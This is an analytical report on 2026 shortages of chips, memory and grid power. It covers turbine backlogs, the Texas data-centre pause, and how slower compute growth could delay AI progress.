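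GPU rents could fall sooner. By late November, the B300's rent was 7% below its October level, amid reports of unsold servers. But lessors were not yet offering large discounts for long contracts. In October a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, only 3.4% less than another quote for one year, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. By comparison, if rents on one-year leases fell by 15% a year, the average over five years would be about 26% below the first year's rent. The two quotes come from different regions and neither is a completed deal, so they are better evidence of what lessors hope to charge than of what customers will pay.

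## Is the shortage of grid power likely to last longer?

The shortage of grid power will probably outlast the shortage of memory. A buyer who orders a large gas turbine today may have to wait until 2032 or later, while memory supply should catch up with demand around late 2028. But electricity makes up only about 5% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so owners can afford expensive alternatives when the grid can't supply power in time. The shortage therefore delays data centres more than it raises the cost of computing.

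### Four different limits

A data centre may lack power because there are too few power plants, too few lines, no permission to connect, or no turbines and transformers to build with. The figures for waiting times in the table come mainly from the International Energy Agency, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Wood Mackenzie and the turbine maker GE Vernova.

| Limit | Typical wait | What could shorten it |
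|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1–3 years for solar and batteries, 5 or more for a large gas plant ordered now | Smaller gas engines, flexible demand |
| Transmission | 4–8 years for a new line in rich countries | Building near existing plants |
| Permission to connect | Almost 5 years for a typical American power plant finished in 2023 | Fewer speculative requests, faster studies |
| Equipment | About 6 years for a large turbine, 2.5–4 years for a large transformer | New factories, cancelled orders |

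Generation is scarce mainly when demand is highest. Demand on the Texas grid reached a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July 2026, up from the previous record of 85.5 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). For most of the year, the grid has spare capacity. Developers are also building new plants quickly. In 2025, American developers planned to add 63 gigawatts, about four fifths of it solar panels and batteries, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. But most grid batteries run for only a few hours, so a data centre that runs constantly still needs another power source, usually gas, during a dark, windless week.

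Demand for permission to connect to the grid is harder to measure, because a request costs little and a developer can file several for one project. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the generating capacity that developers asked to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. No similarly long record exists for data centres, but their developers have the same reasons to request more than they will build.

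### How long is the queue for turbines and transformers?

GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). A year later it had 122 gigawatts, according to *GE Vernova Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. *GE Vernova Reports Strong 2Q 2026 Performance* (2026), in tED magazine, reports that the company planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the queue equals about six years of production. In July 2026 the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and by the end of September it had sold slots for 2032.

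GE Vernova expects to have at least 150 gigawatts of turbines under contract by the end of 2027. About 90 gigawatts would be firm orders and the rest paid reservations, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. HeadTopics' *(3⁺) GE VERNOVA* reports that these contracts would nearly fill the company's factories through 2032. Both statements can be true only if output averages about 30 gigawatts a year from 2028, 50% more than the 2026 target, or if some of the turbines arrive after 2032.

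Turbine prices have risen as the queue has grown. The average price per kilowatt in 2026 should be almost 50% above the 2025 average, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). GE Vernova's operating margin rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year, which dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026) attributes partly to higher prices. That margin covers the whole company, including its weak wind business, and most turbines sold at the new prices have not yet shipped.

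Data centres directly account for only about a fifth of the contracted gas capacity, though utilities also buy turbines partly to serve them. If every direct data-centre order disappeared, the queue for turbines would still be almost five years long.

Transformers and switchgear can arrive sooner. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and the International Energy Agency put the wait for the largest at up to four years. Demand has since jumped. GE Vernova's orders for data-centre electrical equipment rose from $600 million in 2024 to $900 million in roughly the first nine months of 2025 (Utility Dive, 2025) and more than $5 billion in the first half of 2026 (Modern Power Systems, 2026). Some of that increase may come from its purchase in 2026 of the rest of Prolec GE, a transformer maker.

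Prolec invested about $300 million in its American and Mexican plants, with spending expected to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). That suggests new transformer capacity takes about two years to add. Some specialised parts take longer. Trench, a German maker of high-voltage components, has a backlog of nearly $5 billion and yearly revenue of $1.4 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. At that rate, the backlog would take about three and a half years to clear.

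One claim is that American capacity to make electrical equipment has fallen 9% since 2019 while prices have risen 69%. These figures probably come from the Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing capacity and a Bureau of Labor Statistics producer price index. If so, they are a poor guide to transformers. The Federal Reserve's category also includes household appliances, lighting and batteries, so closing a washing-machine factory would lower the index. It also excludes imports, which supply most of the large transformers that American utilities buy. Consumer prices rose by about 30% over the same years, so the 69% increase is closer to 30% after inflation.

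### Why don't turbine makers expand faster?

Gas turbine makers have twice built for demand that disappeared. In the late 1990s, American companies rushed to build gas plants because gas was cheap and many states were opening their power markets to competition. They added about 237 gigawatts of capacity between 2000 and 2010, most of it in the first few years, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Then gas became more expensive, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in December 2001 frightened lenders. Developers cancelled projects, and the power producers NRG, Mirant and Calpine went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005. General Electric's sales of large gas turbines fell by more than half between 2002 and 2004.

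In a second, more recent mistake, General Electric bought the energy business of the French company Alstom in 2015 and later wrote off $23 billion. In 2017 its rival Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while demand would settle at around 110. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), the turbine industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity.

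Today's queue also gives companies less reason to build factories than its size might suggest. If GE Vernova doubled its output to 40 gigawatts a year, it would clear its 122-gigawatt queue in about three years. It would then need 40 gigawatts of new orders every year to keep its factories running at capacity, probably at lower prices.

GE Vernova has reduced its risk by collecting money early, as polysilicon refiners did. Its contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank covers equipment for just under 8 gigawatts at one site in Ohio. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November after revising its equipment purchases for several data-centre projects, including that one. GE Vernova had already received more than half of the contract's value, although deliveries will pick up only in 2028 and 2029. If SoftBank withdrew, other buyers could move up the queue. That would be the quickest way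 to ease the turbine shortage, because it needs no new factory.

### How much does power matter to the cost of computing?

A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs $526 million.

Building the site costs about a hundred times as much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products account for about $35 billion. At the lower total, if the owner pays 10% a year for capital, replaces the $35 billion of equipment after five years and keeps the rest for twenty, the yearly capital cost is about $11.0 billion. Including staff and repairs, which the table leaves out, would make electricity's share even smaller.

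| Source and price of power | Electricity per year | Capital and electricity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, $60/MWh | $0.53 billion | $11.5 billion | – |
| On-site gas, $83/MWh | $0.73 billion | $11.7 billion | +2% |
| Grid, $120/MWh | $1.05 billion | $12.0 billion | +5% |
| Emergency supply, $300/MWh | $2.63 billion | $13.6 billion | +18% |

Even if the equipment lasted ten years, doubling the price of power would add only 7% to costs. Electricity is also a small part of GPU rents. If a B300 draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, its electricity costs $0.12 an hour, compared with an hourly rent of $7.19 in late November.

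Waiting for power costs far more than paying a higher price for it. If the equipment arrives before the power, each idle month wastes about $0.9 billion of capital cost, nearly twice what it would cost to pay double for electricity for a whole year. An owner who expects the delay can order the chips later, but then loses the profit from running them in the meantime. In the memory shortage, by contrast, buyers can usually get the memory they need if they pay enough.

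The figure for on-site gas is a rough estimate. In 2025 the head of NextEra, an American utility, put the cost of a new gas plant at $2,400 per kilowatt. A plant with a third more capacity than the site needs, to cover breakdowns, would cost $3.2 billion, or $43 per megawatt-hour over twenty years. Fuel and upkeep add perhaps $40. If the plant cost twice as much to build, its power would cost $126 per megawatt-hour instead of $83, but the data centre's total cost would rise by only about 5%.

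### Ways around the grid

On-site gas is already in use. Elon Musk's xAI started its first Memphis data centre in 2024 with mobile gas turbines, about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them. Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that will not use the grid, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Small turbines derived from jet engines cost more per kilowatt than large ones, but GE Vernova reported strong demand for them in late 2025. Fuel cells need no turbine, and the investment firm Brookfield agreed in October 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Bloom Energy's fuel cells.

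Batteries can help a site get through the hours when the grid is most strained. Running a 1-gigawatt site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At the 2026 average price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, the packs cost about $470 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site, although installation adds substantially to that. Batteries don't help a site that has neither a grid connection nor a generator to charge them.

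A data centre can also reduce its own demand in those hours. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. The estimate covers only generation, so a region with overloaded power lines could take less. For the 1-gigawatt site, losing 0.25% of its computing would waste about $28 million of capital cost. Google signed agreements with two American utilities in August 2025 to reduce AI work when their grids are under strain.

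Moving elsewhere avoids a local limit but takes time, since a new site needs its own land, permits and fibre-optic links. In Texas a developer may not have to go far, because about 50 counties lie outside the main state grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that projects in those counties, or with purely on-site power, might escape the pause the governor had just ordered.

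### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the Texas grid and stopped new approvals until the audit was complete. ERCOT, which runs that grid, had 474 gigawatts of requests from large users, about 90% from data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

Much of that demand cannot be real. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centres in the queue would cost about $21 trillion, or around two thirds of America's annual economic output. Kern reports that the state's chief utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Texas had begun to make requests more expensive. By 24 July, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first combined study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments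 In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1-gigawatt site, or 0.1% of its cost, so it deters only developers without serious backers.

The audit stopped that study, which was supposed to speed up grid connections. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that on-site gas plants need. The agency issued some construction permits anyway but later suspended them, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Developers who built on-site gas plants could therefore avoid needing approval for a grid connection, but they still needed an air permit.

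Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November, and the environmental agency resumed its reviews two weeks later. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The audit was unfinished on 3 December, four months after the order, though 95% of projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later. Completing the audit may not restart connections for long, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own when she takes office in January.

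Projects that already had power kept going. Oracle said in September that it had received six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, and Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts. The pause mainly affects sites that would have opened later, so its full effect will not be visible for some time.

### Is power the limit that matters most?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than a shortage of chips. Epoch AI argued a month later that power was unlikely to hold back American AI much, because AI companies can afford solutions that other electricity users cannot.

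Prices in 2026 suggest that power isn't the only limit. Chip buyers are paying several times as much for memory, which they would have little reason to do if chips were piling up for lack of electricity. Rents for GPUs already running fell at the same time as unsold servers were reported in November, which suggests weaker demand rather than a power shortage. In April, an analyst at the research firm Omdia listed power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing as limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Which of these delays a project depends on the site.

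On-site gas cannot fully remove the limit, because data centres and utilities buy turbines from the same factories. If data centres kept a fifth of GE Vernova's output, they would get about 4 gigawatts a year directly, enough for five campuses the size of Abilene. Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi and makers of engines and fuel cells add to that supply. To get more, data centres would have to outbid utilities for turbines, which they can afford to do, or wait for grid power.

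## How much would these shortages slow AI progress?

A shortage that halved the yearly growth factor of computing for two years would probably delay the most capable AI systems by six to ten months. The price of what today's systems can do should still fall each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. The length of the delay depends mostly on how much computing it takes to find better methods, and researchers disagree about that.

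### Three trends that a shortage affects differently

A shortage raises the price of computing, such as an hour's use of a GPU. It also slows growth in the total computing in use, but that total rarely falls, because old chips keep running while factories ship new ones. The price of a given AI capability, such as answering science questions as well as GPT-4 did, also depends on algorithms, the methods for training and running a model, so better algorithms can lower it even while computing gets more expensive.

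Suppose the price of computing doubles within a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a task to a third. The task then costs 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 of its old price. Without the shortage it would have cost 0.33, so the shortage has doubled the user's bill, but the user only sees a falling price. Computing would have to triple in price within a year to cancel the gain from algorithms, and GPU rents rose by less than that in 2026, even on the indexes with the largest increases.

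Developers need more total computing to train a better model. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If growth drops to 2.5x a year for two years, the amount used grows 6.25-fold instead of 25-fold, which leaves it at a quarter of the level it would have reached. Growing fourfold at the earlier rate takes ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years, so developers would be about ten months behind. The table shows how this lag changes under three assumptions about growth after the second year.

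| End of year | Growth returns to 5x | Growth rises to 10x | Growth stays at 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 4 | 10 months | none | 21 months |

The lag closes only if computing temporarily grows faster than it did before the shortage, which could happen in a glut. If finished chips are sitting idle for lack of electricity, their owners can switch them on together once the power arrives, but if the chips were never made, factories would first have to produce more than the old trend required.

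### Has the growth of computing slowed?

The computing capacity that buyers add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The effect of the 2026 shortages is therefore much clearer in prices than in quantities.

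The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, while the world's stock, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025. But if companies with a quarter of the stock kept growing 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would own all of it after about three years.

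When a shortage raises prices, spending on computing grows faster than the amount of computing it buys. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If the price of computing doubled in a year, a company that quadrupled its spending would get only twice as much computing.

Growth in training compute may also slow for reasons unrelated to any shortage. Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. If chips run short in the same year, the two effects will be hard to separate, just as analysts could not easily separate the effect of the Thai floods from that of slower technical progress in hard disks.

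### What does a given capability cost?

Epoch AI tracked the price per token, the unit of text that language models process, for models reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40x a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9x and 900x a year. The fastest declines came in the most recent year, so it is less clear that they will last.

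Newer models often produce many more tokens per question, so the cost of answering a question can rise even as the price per token falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5x to 10x a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition leaves sellers little profit. They then removed the usual fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3x a year.

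Anyone who repeats that calculation with 2026 data will have to change the last step. If hardware has become more expensive, subtracting the usual fall in its price will underestimate algorithmic progress.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending. A computing shortage therefore matters more to people who need the best model than to those satisfied with last year's.

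*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the average price change across models on sale, instead of following the cheapest one. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and finds that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. The OECD's earlier index, which Zhu cites, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

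| Estimate | Period | Price of a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | About three years | Fell 9x–900x a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | April 2024–November 2025 | Fell 5x–10x a year |
| Zhu, per token | January–December 2025 | Fell about 2.4x a year |
| Zhu, per token | December 2025–July 2026 | Rose about 5% in total |

The central estimate changes sign in the last row, but its interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%, so Zhu's estimate doesn't establish whether prices rose or fell. A continued fall of 40% a year would have lowered the price by about 26% in those seven months. That is outside the interval, so the decline probably slowed.

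There is fairly good evidence that higher hardware prices did not cause the stall. Models already on sale kept almost the same posted prices through July 2026, so sellers were not visibly passing on higher GPU rents, though they may have reduced discounts. Zhu's index falls in steps, when someone releases a cheap, capable new model, and two months account for half of the total decline, so seven months without such a release could be chance.

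Differences in method do not fully explain why Zhu's rates are so much lower than the others. Even among the cheapest capable models in his data, prices fell only 37 to 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but with token counts from only one or two months, he could not establish any decline. He cites another Epoch AI study that found a fall of about 13x a year since 2023, which he cannot test with his data.

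Progress in AI capabilities shows no slowdown so far. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored about 152 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 160 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Scores therefore rose by about 1 point a month until April and about 1.2 points a month after that. But developers had probably secured much of the computing for these models before prices rose sharply, so a delay caused by the shortage might not be visible yet.

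### From slower computing to later capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing would delay AI agents. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. The research organisation METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

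Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the computing used for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If computing grows steadily, the logarithm of A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E.

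Whitfill and colleagues add that computing and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates, and that training and experiments receive constant shares of the computing. The time horizon's growth rate must then be proportional to that of computing. If computing growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Growth is measured on a log scale here, so half of 5x a year is about 2.2x, not 2.5x.

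In the example above, annual growth in computing drops from 5x to 2.5x, a 43% fall in the logarithmic growth rate. Two such years bring only about 14 months of ordinary progress, so computing and capabilities both fall ten months behind. The loss is smaller if algorithms improve 3x a year whether or not computing slows. The product A·C would then normally grow 15x a year, and the 4x shortfall in computing after two years would equal ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years of progress, or about six months.

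The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks.

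They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing, which slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the time horizon grows faster than the seven-month trend, agents reach each milestone earlier and the delay shrinks.

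If larger models bring diminishing returns, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The forecast also assumes that the amount of computing each dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. A shortage would slow that growth, so the delay on the same budget would be longer than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

### A short delay or the start of slower growth?

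In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls the present shortage transitory. Companies plan to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres, models are becoming cheaper to run, and the early 2026 surge in demand came mostly from software development. TSMC alone planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. The blogger Martin Alderson expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and ease once new chip factories open in 2028, which fits the schedule of the main memory plants.

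Demand could grow faster than that supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed was growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year. Efficiency gains of about 3x a year would be just enough to close that gap if they created no new demand. But *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that they do create new demand, and that each tenfold fall in the cost of a token increases token use more than tenfold.

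Some of these figures also understate how fast supply has grown. By November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, although the chips' raw computing power had grown only 2.6x. If demand still outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those smaller models would soon match today's best, so even a long shortage wouldn't necessarily leave ordinary users with worse AI than they have now.

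The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks making models bigger no longer drives progress as it did, and that developers now rely on very different methods. The rising cost of running frontier models supports his concern that the best systems will become expensive to use. But the same capability usually becomes much cheaper within a year or two, so the rising cost doesn't show that progress will stop.

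Epoch AI gives another reason to expect slower growth, and it would still apply after the memory shortage ended. Companies could once rent the computing they needed almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next increase, so longer waits slow growth. The old trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but on this reasoning it would arrive around 2035.

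This estimate is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before raising the money. Epoch AI accepts that the wait may lengthen by much less than a year for each tenfold increase, but still expects some slowdown.

### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

A chip shortage might partly offset its own effect on AI progress, because laboratories that cannot get enough chips have good reason to do more with each one. China is the closest thing to a test of this idea, since American export controls have kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies since 2022.

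The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek seemed to confirm the idea in January 2025 when it released DeepSeek-R1. According to *Photons = Tokens*, the model was close to the frontier and cost roughly a tenth as much to run as others. It accounts for about a third of the February 2025 fall in Zhu's index.

But efficiency has not closed the capability gap. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Chinese laboratories make some of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

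Low prices also make Chinese models look more efficient than they are. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much, but Kimi scored 8 points lower on the capabilities index. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's maker sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost less than four times as much to run as Kimi, which is probably a much smaller model. OpenAI also sells a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, at about Kimi's price.

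Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of open-weight models fell slightly more slowly than that of closed models, which are mostly American. This suggests that scarcity did not make Chinese developers unusually inventive. The evidence is weak, though, because shrinking profit margins on closed models could hide a Chinese advantage, and not all open-weight models are Chinese.

China also had more chips than the export controls were meant to allow. It recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Chinese laboratories could also learn from research and models that others had paid for. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. This saves resources, but someone must first train the larger model.

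Scarcity may have encouraged Chinese developers to save computing power, but American developers with far more chips were saving it quickly too. Solar firms likewise kept using less silicon long after their shortage ended.

### Algorithmic research needs computing too

Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a shortage leaves them fewer chips to run them on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an earlier report that efficiency gains were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in computing.

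Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes work by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6, or only 9% a year. If that division is right, slower growth in computing would make some future improvements much less useful, even if researchers still discovered them.

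Estimates of total algorithmic progress are very uncertain. The same paper puts the inference-price estimate at 3.22x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5x from time horizons, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x. At the lower ends of these ranges, a year of algorithmic gains would be canceled if the price of computing doubled.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that AI systems that automate research could keep improving algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume in their main model that extra researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference.

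Their alternative version lets researchers substitute for some of the computing. It uses estimates that labour provides about two thirds of the input to algorithmic research and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. The drop from 5x to 2.5x for two years then causes a delay of about nine months instead of ten. Research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to avoid any delay.

A company can't hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI agents at that rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. That figure measures usage rather than completed research. The agents also need computing power.
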